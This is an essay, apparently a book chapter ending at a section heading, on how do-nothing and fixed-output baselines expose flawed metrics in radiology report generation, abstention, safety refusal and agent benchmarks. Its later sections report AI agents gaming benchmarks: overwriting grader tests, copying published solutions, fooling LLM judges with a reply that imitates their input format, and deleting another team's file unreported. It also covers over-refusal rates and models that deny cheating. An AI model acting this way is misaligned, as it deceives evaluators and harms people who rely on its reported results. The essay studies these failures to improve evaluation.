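Like a detector that never flags anything, software that writes text can respond the same way to every input. A report generator can describe every X-ray as normal, a question-answering model can always say "I don't know", and a chatbot can refuse every request. Researchers have used metrics that give each of these systems a good, sometimes perfect, score.

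### The fixed normal report

Most of a radiologist's report describes normal findings, such as clear lungs or a heart of normal size. Evaluators test report-writing software by comparing its text with a reference, the report that a radiologist wrote about the same image. Early studies used metrics from machine translation and text summarisation. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a text also occur in the reference, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Radiologists describe normal anatomy in much the same words each time, so a single normal report, reused for every image, matches much of almost any reference.

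*Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (2020) found that even naive baselines did nearly as well as the best report-writing models. Word overlap does not expose a model that gives every case the same report, but the area under the ROC curve would, because a constant answer always scores 0.5.

Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, trained a model to write reports without using any images. Its diagnostic accuracy on a public collection of chest X-rays from Indiana was 0.91, compared with 0.877 for a well-known captioning network that did use the images. They then randomly shuffled the captioning network's reports among the patients. Accuracy fell only to 0.862, a drop that was not statistically significant, so using the right X-ray had added very little to the network's accuracy.

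*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* reports that BLEU and a similar word-overlap metric scored random sentences from real reports higher than text assembled from common word sequences, even though the assembled text was more clinically accurate.

These faults still matter because newer systems that read CT scans can drift towards a fixed report during training. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, call this "template collapse". Of the five systems they compared, SAMF had the highest ROUGE-L score (0.388) but the lowest F1 for detecting 18 abnormalities (0.097). It found essentially none of the rarest quarter of those abnormalities. The researchers' own system had by far the highest F1 (0.486) but the lowest BLEU.

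### From words to findings

The obvious repair was to compare what the reports say about the patient. Researchers have tried this in several ways, which *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises:

- **CheXbert F1** uses a program that reads each report and decides which of 14 labels apply, such as pneumothorax, fracture or "No Finding". It then calculates F1 over the labels.
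- **RadGraph F1** extracts body parts, observations and the relations between them, and measures how far the two reports overlap.
- **RadCliQ** combines RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity, BLEU and a measure of similar meaning, with weights that bring the result closer to radiologists' judgements. Lower is better.
- **GREEN** asks a language model to list the findings that match and the clinically significant errors. The score is the number of matches divided by matches plus errors.

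Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, ran two trivial baselines through all four. One gave every patient the same normal report, and the other gave everyone the most common report. The table compares the baselines with four report-writing models on the Indiana collection, where most patients are healthy. "Pooled" F1 counts all labels together, and "averaged" F1 gives each label equal weight.

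| | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, averaged | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same normal report | 0.615 | 0.323 | 0.420 | 0.040 | 0.77 |
| Most common report | 0.649 | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.040 | 0.78 |
| CheXagent-2 | 0.407 | 0.222 | 0.399 | 0.277 | 1.40 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.597 | 0.333 | 0.523 | 0.280 | 0.72 |
| MedGemma | 0.649 | 0.337 | 0.491 | 0.190 | 0.76 |
| CheXOne | 0.608 | 0.344 | 0.549 | 0.268 | 0.67 |

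No model in the study had a higher GREEN score than the most common report. CheXagent-2 did worse than both baselines on every metric except averaged CheXbert F1.

Averaged F1 closes the loophole because a normal report can earn credit for only one of the 14 labels, "No Finding". *Ran Score* (2026) compared several report-writing models and found that averaged scores were consistently lower than pooled ones, which it links to the difficulty of detecting rare abnormalities. The labels don't record a finding's side or size, so a report can get full credit even if it puts fluid around the wrong lung or calls a large pneumothorax small. F1 also gives some credit to a model that reports every condition for every patient. If a condition is present in 10% of patients, such a model gets an F1 of 0.18 for that label, close to MedGemma's average of 0.190.

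The baselines do much worse on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital where more patients are ill. Using the most common report for every patient gets a GREEN score of 0.188 there, while the better models get about 0.31. A GREEN score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a fixed report on the same patients, just as an F1 score is without the prevalence.

*Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025) added default sentences describing organs as normal to its reports. The mean GREEN score rose from 0.392 to 0.470, and the pelvis score from 0.526 to 0.708, while another metric based on medical terms barely changed and BLEU fell. GREEN's formula also explains this rise. Suppose a report contains two correct abnormal findings and two significant errors, for a score of 0.5. Adding six correct statements about healthy organs raises it to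 8/10, or 0.8, although the software has found no more disease. Such statements are useful because doctors want to know that an organ looks normal, but a default sentence doesn't show that the software examined the organ.

### Counting the errors

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) drops the credit for matches. It uses a language model to split both reports into single findings, match them, and grade each difference by how much it would matter to the patient. The main score is the number of significant errors per report, counting both missed findings and unsupported ones. On 200 reports that six radiologists had checked, these error counts had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the radiologists' counts, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.81 among the radiologists. Asking the same language model how many significant errors a report contained did about as well, so most of this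 agreement doesn't depend on the matching.

Padding a report can't improve an error count. Saying nothing can, as the next table shows.

| Collection | Fixed normal report | Empty report | Best model | Models that beat the fixed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 2.53 | 2.86 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| Chest CT (CT-RATE) | 2.11 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
| Abdominal CT (Merlin-CT) | 5.34 | 5.40 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |
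| Abdominal and pelvic CT (AMOS-MM) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |

Corbière and colleagues conclude that most CT models are worse than a normal template. Their evidence includes one model that reported a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, including 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate.

The ranking also depends on the error count weighting a missed finding and an unsupported finding equally, as accuracy did with misses and false alarms in Finley's tornado forecasts. With equal weights, a model beats a report that claims no findings only if about half or more of its own claims are right. On MIMIC-CXR, the three models that beat the fixed report had a precision of 50–54% for significant findings, and the other seven had 32–43%.

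One of those seven, MedGemma 1.5, conveyed 38% of the significant findings, while the fixed report conveyed 13%. MedGemma 1.5 still scored slightly worse, with 2.62 errors to the fixed report's 2.53. If a missed finding counted twice as much as an unsupported one, MedGemma 1.5 would score better, with 4.40 penalty points to 5.01. Corbière and colleagues publish the two kinds of error separately, so a hospital can do this calculation with its own weights.

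For follow-up scans, copying the patient's previous report is a stronger trivial baseline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, found that GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma scored only slightly better than this baseline. Doctors most need a new report when the disease has changed, and a copied report leaves that change out.

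### Training on the report metrics

Three recent studies trained models to raise these scores, with quite different results.

In *CheXalign* (2024), researchers had a model write four reports for each X-ray, then trained it to prefer the one with the highest GREEN score to the one with the lowest. With the settings that gave the best GREEN score, reports grew from an average of 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. The researchers then changed the metric. If a report was longer than the reference, they divided its score by the ratio of its length to the reference's. Choosing the settings by this new score brought the average down to 69 words. CheXbert scores, which were not used in training, still improved from an average of 47.9 to 51.4, so the model had probably also become better at describing disease. The correction has no effect on reports that are too short.

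Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) compared three possible rewards in *REVA-PO*. RadGraph F1 could give a higher score to a string of medical keywords than to a readable report. F1 over the 14 labels varied so much from one report to the next that training collapsed early. The team therefore went back to BLEU, although researchers had spent years trying to replace it.

Their case for BLEU is that it usually agreed with the label score. Among reports the model wrote for the same X-ray, the two scores agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report was better or worse than the group's average. After training on BLEU, they agreed 80.5% of the time, and the final label score was 4.5% higher than that of earlier methods. This is a reasonable argument for a model that already writes varied, sensible reports. But as with the correlated proxies described earlier, agreement on the reports a model writes now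 is weak evidence of agreement on kinds of report it hasn't yet written.

The Microsoft team behind the copying baseline first trained its model to raise a weighted sum of three components of RadCliQ. In a second stage, the team added a reward for fewer errors, as counted by a language model, and a penalty for moving too far from the model's first-stage behaviour. Without the error-count reward, the number of errors fluctuated with no lasting improvement. Mixing measures probably helps because keyword stuffing or padding that raises one component tends to lower another.

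Four radiologists then rated the reports out of 5. The new model averaged 3.92, GPT-5 3.77 and an earlier specialised system 3.56. The new model made 2.49 errors per report, barely fewer than GPT-5's 2.58, but its rating for factual accuracy was clearly higher (4.32 against 3.77). Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that training on such metrics can produce reports that doctors prefer, though the improvement is modest.

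### Scoring "I don't know"

In tests of factual knowledge, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. If the metric only rewards correct answers, a guess can never lower the score, so the best strategy is to guess when unsure. If the metric only penalises wrong answers, the best strategy is never to answer.

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, shows both problems. It counted an answer as truthful if it stated nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would have been 100% truthful. The test therefore also rated whether each answer was informative, and reported the share of answers that were both. On that combined measure, "I have no comment" and a false answer both score zero, so a model that doesn't know the answer might as well guess.

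A penalty can make abstaining worthwhile without making it always best. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to earn *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) by answering. This is above zero when:

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, an evaluator sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives:

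*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

Net benefit gives a false alarm the same weight. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, while the second abstains.

| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains | Model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
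| 0% | 0 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 | 0 |

Guessing wins in the first two rows because a 25% chance of being right exceeds the required confidence. In the last two rows, the guesser does worse than a model that never answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. They compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. They think adding more tests for false statements won't be enough, because developers care most about the established benchmarks, so the scoring of those benchmarks has to change. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also describes the vast majority of evaluations as grading answers only as right or wrong.

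Some newer tests penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, equivalent to a *t* of 50%. In the first results, only three models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have beaten all the others because they gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though many of them answered thousands of questions correctly.

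### Limits of the penalty

A penalty can discourage a model from guessing only if the model can detect that it is guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, and cites TruthfulQA to illustrate that models can repeat familiar human misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a misconception will state it even when *t* is 90%. Kalai and colleagues' proposal would still help with the other errors, but it isn't clear what share of false statements they make up.

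Models also don't follow a stated threshold exactly. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B stopped answering below about 39% confidence when it was given no threshold. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points. When the researchers stated a threshold, each extra percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold, so the model's choices were more cautious than the rule requires.

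Heavy penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of grading errors. An exact-match grader can reject a correct answer because its list of accepted wordings is incomplete. Suppose a model answers every question correctly but the grader rejects 5% of its answers. With a *t* of 90%, its average score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.50 instead of 1. A weaker model that correctly answered only the easiest half of the questions, in standard wording, and abstained on the rest would score the same. Asking for a probability with each answer and using a proper score removes the need to choose a single *t*, but the grader still has to recognise a correct answer.

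Evaluators can also report the two kinds of mistake separately, without setting a penalty. *RefusalBench* (2025) does this for questions about a supplied document, some of which the document can't answer. GPT-4o wrongly declined 62.8% of the answerable questions but tried to answer only 4.3% of those it should have declined. For o4-mini, a smaller model from the same company, the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, GPT-4o does better than o4-mini only if a wrongly attempted answer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. The benchmark doesn't measure how much worse a wrongly attempted answer is, and the difference is presumably greater for questions about drug doses than for questions about films.

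### Refusing harmful requests

A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a safety test that contains only dangerous requests, such as how to build a weapon, and counts the harmful answers.

The first fix was to test for wrongful refusals as well. XSTest, one of the best-known tests of this kind, includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes it as 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and calculates the over-refusal rate from the safe ones alone. On its own, that rate has the reverse loophole, because a model that obeys every request never refuses wrongly. Combining all 450 prompts into one accuracy figure doesn't work either, because a model that always obeys would score 56% and one that always refuses would score 44%.

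Evaluators therefore need to measure both rates reliably. *Safety for Whom?* uses a second model to decide whether each response is a refusal. If the second model's output lacks the expected phrase, the evaluation counts the response as an answer. This default can make the tested model look more helpful than it is on safe prompts and more dangerous than it is on unsafe ones.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports how often 72 models broke safety rules and how often they refused harmless instructions when controlling a simulated care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models, which the researchers take to mean that the safest models aren't simply refusing everything. That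 is a fair description of the group, but an individual model could still score well by refusing too much, and one that refuses a third of harmless instructions owes at least some of its safety score to caution.

Two rates don't give a ranking, so some researchers combine them into one score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the document test of the same name, uses Youden's J on requests about biological research. J is the same as the Peirce score, and here it equals the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the refusal rate on legitimate ones. A model that always refuses scores zero, as does one that always obeys. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the study, but its J was close to zero because it refused legitimate and dangerous requests at similar rates. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 but refused only about half as often, so a ranking by refusal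 rate would have put these two in the opposite order.

J gives a percentage point of either rate the same weight, whatever the requests are. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. If they made up 1 in 1,000, a model that refused 5% of legitimate requests would refuse about 50 of them for each dangerous request it received. But one detailed answer about a pathogen could do more harm than thousands of needless refusals, and J counts it the same as an answer that repeats a textbook.

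### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes an alternative to refusal training. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer or decline a request, which works badly for questions that have both innocent and harmful uses when the user's purpose is unclear. Safe-completion training instead bases the reward on the content of the answer. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gains reward for helping, either directly or by offering a safer alternative. For instance, a model asked about a dangerous chemical reaction might explain the general principle and the hazards but leave out the quantities.

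OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and compared it with o3, an earlier model with refusal training. The company reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use questions, failed less severely, and gave much more helpful answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI's controlled experiments are better evidence of that.

Scaling the penalty by severity fixes one of J's faults, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness justifies a small amount of harm. The reward also depends on judging each answer correctly, which is harder than spotting a refusal, and automatic judges can wrongly give high scores to fixed text. A model could degenerate in a new way, by answering every borderline question with the same general advice and a suggestion to consult an expert. This is safe and sounds helpful, but like a normal report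 issued for every case, it doesn't depend on the details of the question.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a clear line between requests that a model answers and those it declines, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives when it declines. This makes it easier to check whether the model declined the requests it should have. However, the model still has to decide whether to answer or decline each request, which is the difficulty OpenAI was trying to avoid.

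Partial answers also make the older metrics harder to interpret. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured how often models refused dangerous scientific requests and how often they gave harmful answers. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. DrugAgent, a research assistant built on the same model, would have looked far more dangerous if judged by refusals alone, because it refused only 8.7%, but it gave harmful answers to just 1.3%.

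In other cases, harmful answers did increase when refusals fell. Under an automated attack that keeps rewording a request, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time and gave harmful answers 2% of the time. Inside a chemistry assistant, it refused 6% of the time and gave harmful answers 60% of the time. For GPT-6-Luna without an attack, at least 51% of responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Those responses could include careful partial help, vague advice and misunderstandings, which the refusal and harmful-answer rates don't separate.

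## Agents that do nothing and answers that never change

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text. At an airline's help desk, it might look up a booking, move a passenger to another flight and issue a refund, so comparing its words with a reference text would miss most of its work. Evaluators usually let the agent work in a simulated company instead. When the agent stops, a program compares the company's database with the one a correct solution would produce, and the agent passes if the two match.

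This approach accepts any route to the right end state, so it allows for the many sensible ways of handling a booking. But in some tasks the right end state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that stops immediately, without reading the request, passes all of them.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters on τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service jobs described earlier. Their do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. A GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks.

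### A refund the airline should refuse

The high airline figure comes from τ-bench tasks that are impossible by design. The benchmark includes customers who ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, because a good agent has to know when to refuse. The table shows how four agents would fare if a customer asked for a refund on such a ticket and the test checked only the database.

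| Agent | What it does | Database at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable, and explains this | Unchanged | Pass |
| Mistaken | Looks up the wrong ticket and refuses for the wrong reason | Unchanged | Pass |
| Idle | Returns nothing | Unchanged | Pass |
| Too generous | Pays the refund | Changed | Fail |

The task is still useful, because an agent that gives away money would be expensive to employ, but its results don't distinguish the competent agent from the mistaken and idle ones.

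Tasks like this make the overall score hard to interpret. Out of every 100 airline tasks, 38 are impossible. An agent that scores 35 might have completed 35 of the 62 possible tasks (56%) and wrongly changed something in all the impossible ones. Or it might have completed none of the possible tasks and left the database alone in 35 of the impossible ones.

Evaluators could check the reply as well as the database. The idle agent would then fail, but an agent that told every customer "I'm sorry, your ticket is non-refundable" would pass. A stronger fix is to add a second task, in which a customer makes the same request about a refundable ticket, and to give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that did nothing, always refused or always paid would then fail. Evaluators could also drop the impossible tasks. This would remove the idle agent's advantage, but the test could no longer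 catch an agent that always pays.

In another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader checks whether the agent's reply contains a particular piece of database text. An agent that pastes the entire database into its reply passes all of these. An agent that combined this trick with the previous one could pass 40% of the airline tasks without understanding any request.

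### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent test. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task. A pass is good evidence of ability only when both conditions hold.

They examined ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The next table gives four examples besides τ-bench.

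| Benchmark | Agent's job | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents could overwrite the grader's own tests | 100% possible with nothing solved |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | An empty reply passed when the answer was "N/A", and irrelevant additions went unpunished | 1.4–5.2% too high |
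| OSWorld | Operating a computer | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on those tasks |

The OSWorld case shows that a faulty test can also hide ability, because a capable agent that fails a broken task gets the same score as one that lacks the skill.

The two conditions overlap in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing both as an example of poor task validity and as a failure of outcome checks. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules, and it can do so because the grader checks too little.

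To help designers find such flaws, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Several of its checks bear directly on the loopholes above:

- **Isolation:** clear away leftovers from earlier tasks, and keep the agent away from the answers and the grader's files.
- **A working solution:** run an automatic solver to show that each task is possible.
- **Odd results:** investigate when agents fail easy tasks, which suggests a broken task, or pass only hard ones, which suggests a shortcut.
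- **End states:** accept every correct end state, check that the agent has not changed anything it should have left alone, and make the correct state too complex to reach by a trivial change.
- **Replies:** make sure that an agent cannot pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer.
- **Baselines:** report suitable comparisons alongside the results.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking whether the database had executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5%. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug. They found that the agents could directly access a server they were supposed to reach only through the attack. Blocking that access lowered success rates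 by 10%.

### A script that matched the leading models

The software around an agent can also do the agent's work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* is partly an audit of ComtradeBench, its researchers' own benchmark. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable simulated service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean set. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

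The script did so well because a fixed program around each model retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the models almost nothing to decide. Separately, the grader never compared the submitted records with the true ones. For example, it checked that the number of records matched the number stated in the submission itself. A file with no records but a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

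Correcting either fault alone would not have helped much. A better grader would still have graded the fixed program's work, and giving the models more to do would have been pointless if the grader couldn't detect mistakes. The researchers therefore let the models make the decisions and used F1 to score the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been almost indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

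The zeros may not all reflect poor decisions, because the new version also required models to write out the cleaned records themselves. A weak model could make sensible decisions and still fail at copying. Some models were also less reliable than their average scores suggested. GPT-4o came fifth on average but scored zero in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

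### One reply to 805 requests

Open-ended requests, such as "write a poem about autumn", leave no database to check, so evaluators often use a language model to judge the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test in 2024, gave a model 805 requests, and a version of GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a reference model. The model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a program that ignored the request and always returned the same text. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate after correction for length was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best scored 8.96.

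The successful text imitated the format in which the judge received the two answers, so the judge evaluated a made-up comparison instead of the real one. Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed replies containing praise for their own accuracy and clarity, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They refined the successful text with an automatic search on a different, public set of requests, so keeping the test's own requests secret would not have stopped it from working.

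AlpacaEval adjusted win rates for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers, which gives developers a reason to pad. The fixed text was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. Adjusting for length makes sense when a judge has compared two answers and may have overrated the longer one, but here the judge had not really compared the answers.

These results come from a particular generation of judges and tests. More recent benchmarks, such as MultiVerse, often give the judge a narrower job by supplying a reference answer and a list of specific requirements. Zhu and colleagues' checklist also includes measuring how often a judge agrees with people and making the judge resistant to manipulation. A judge could still be fooled, but checking whether a message confirms a 7 p.m. booking leaves less room for error than choosing the better of two answers.

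### Testing the test with an idle agent

Running an idle agent takes almost no effort, and researchers have started to do it routinely. In the September 2026 probe of τ-bench described earlier, an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. That is a small problem when evaluating an agent that passes 80% of the tasks, but a serious one when studying the weakest models.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests a do-nothing agent on its own benchmark, which simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent gives the same uninformative reply to every request, and it passed none of the tasks.

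MultiVerse uses up to four checks, and an agent must pass all that apply:

1. Ordinary code tests required facts about the final database, such as whether the agent sent exactly one reply to an email.
2. A language model compares all the agent's database changes with those of a correct solution, and looks for changes the agent should not have made.
3. A language model compares the agent's final message with a reference response.
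4. A language model checks whether the agent followed any special instructions, such as asking before it spends money.

A fixed reply that fooled the judges would still fail the code check on any task that requires a change to the database. Every reference solution also uses at least three different tools, so an agent can't solve any task correctly by doing nothing.

Requiring an attempt to pass several checks raises the chance of rejecting good work, because any one check can wrongly fail it. If four independent checks each rejected 2% of correct attempts, about 8% of correct attempts would fail. Yang and colleagues therefore audited the checks. People agreed with the language-model judges in 92% to 100% of the cases they reviewed, depending on the check. An automated review of disagreements suggested that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts, and the team then corrected the overly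 strict rules.

Even if an idle agent scores zero, other agents may also succeed through shortcuts the designers didn't intend. One group of MultiVerse tasks leaves out a fact that only the user knows, such as how many bread rolls a customer wants, and tests whether the agent asks. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent never consulted the user. Most of these attempts failed, but 248 of the 18,000 attempts succeeded without asking, usually because a default choice happened to be right or the files contained a hint. An agent that always guesses the obvious default would therefore be a more demanding baseline than one that does nothing.

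### When agents cheat

Idle agents pass by accident, but capable agents can also look for ways around a task, and they have become good at finding them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. Dreadnode counted searching for a published solution or trying to take the string from the test's own files as cheating, but allowed agents to read about general techniques.

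Kouremetis reports three rates, each as a share of all attempts:

- **Pass rate:** the agent submitted the right string, by whatever means.
- **Solve rate:** the agent submitted the right string without cheating.
- **Cheat propensity:** the agent cheated or tried to, whether or not it passed.

In 506 attempts (22 models on 23 puzzles) with no instruction about cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Cheat propensity was 33.0%.

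| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheated** | 78 | 89 | 167 |
| **Did not cheat** | 132 | 207 | 339 |
| **Total** | 210 | 296 | 506 |

More than half of the attempts that involved cheating failed anyway, so an audit of successful runs alone would have missed them.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for this first condition, since the agents had web search and hadn't been told not to look up solutions. The word refers more to the damage to the test than to disobedience. Two further conditions added instructions against cheating. The stricter one listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure. Under it, cheat propensity fell to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating. Four models cheated more when given an instruction not to.

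The solve rate probably understates what the models could do, because it counts an attempt as unsolved when the model looked up a solution it might have found unaided. It is still a much better guide than the pass rate, which was up to five times as high for individual models.

### Why cheating rates differ so much

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The comparable figure in the new audit is 37.1%. The difference could come from the models, the web tools that Dreadnode gave every agent, or how thoroughly each team searched for cheating. NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

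Researchers have tried several ways of detecting cheating:

- **Reading the log.** In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gives agents programming problems that are easy to cheat on, a language-model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Extra hidden tests of the code added little.
- **Planting a loophole.** Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes tasks with built-in loopholes that automatically record when an agent uses them. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion, but the record covers only the planted loopholes.
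- **Asking the agent.** This works badly. The UK AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports.

How often a model cheats depends on the situation, so even a perfect detector would not give each model a single cheating rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When a team's shared record of past work was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

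MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. That rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so it would be a poor prediction of how often the model cheats elsewhere.

### A cheating rate of zero

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

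| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the better models is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

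A cheating rate has the same loophole as a safety test that counts only harmful answers. An agent that attempts nothing never cheats, so it would score 0% and rank first. Less extreme versions are more likely in practice. For example, a developer could lower the rate by training an agent to give up early, since many agents cheat only after an honest approach fails.

There is no sign that GPT-6.2 Astra got its low rate this way. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest average success rate on MultiVerse, at 70.0%. Success on other tasks doesn't rule out cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest cheating rate in the table, did better than any other model on MultiVerse's single-turn tasks with special instructions. Buyers therefore need both cheating rates and success rates, preferably from the same runs. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker shows cheating rates without success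 rates.

The next table applies Kouremetis's three rates to four invented agents, each with 100 tasks.

| Agent | Pass rate | Solve rate | Cheat propensity | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Gives up when stuck | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheats when stuck | 60% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| More skilled, sometimes cheats | 55% | 50% | 10% | 9% |

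The habitual cheat, which cheats on 70 tasks, ranks first by pass rate. The idle agent ties on cheat propensity with one that honestly solves 30 tasks. The solve rate identifies the most skilled agent, but is the same for the idle agent and the habitual cheat. Reporting the solve rate and cheat propensity together distinguishes all four agents.

Choosing between the second and fourth agents still requires judging how bad cheating is. The fourth solves 20 more tasks and cheats on 10, so it is the better choice only if the harm from one instance of cheating is smaller than the benefit of two honest solutions. That may be the case for programming puzzles but not when an agent can delete other people's files.

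The solve rate also has to come from a test that an agent fails if it does nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything would have a cheating rate of 0% and a solve rate of 38%.

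## How metrics are revised, and whether revision can finish

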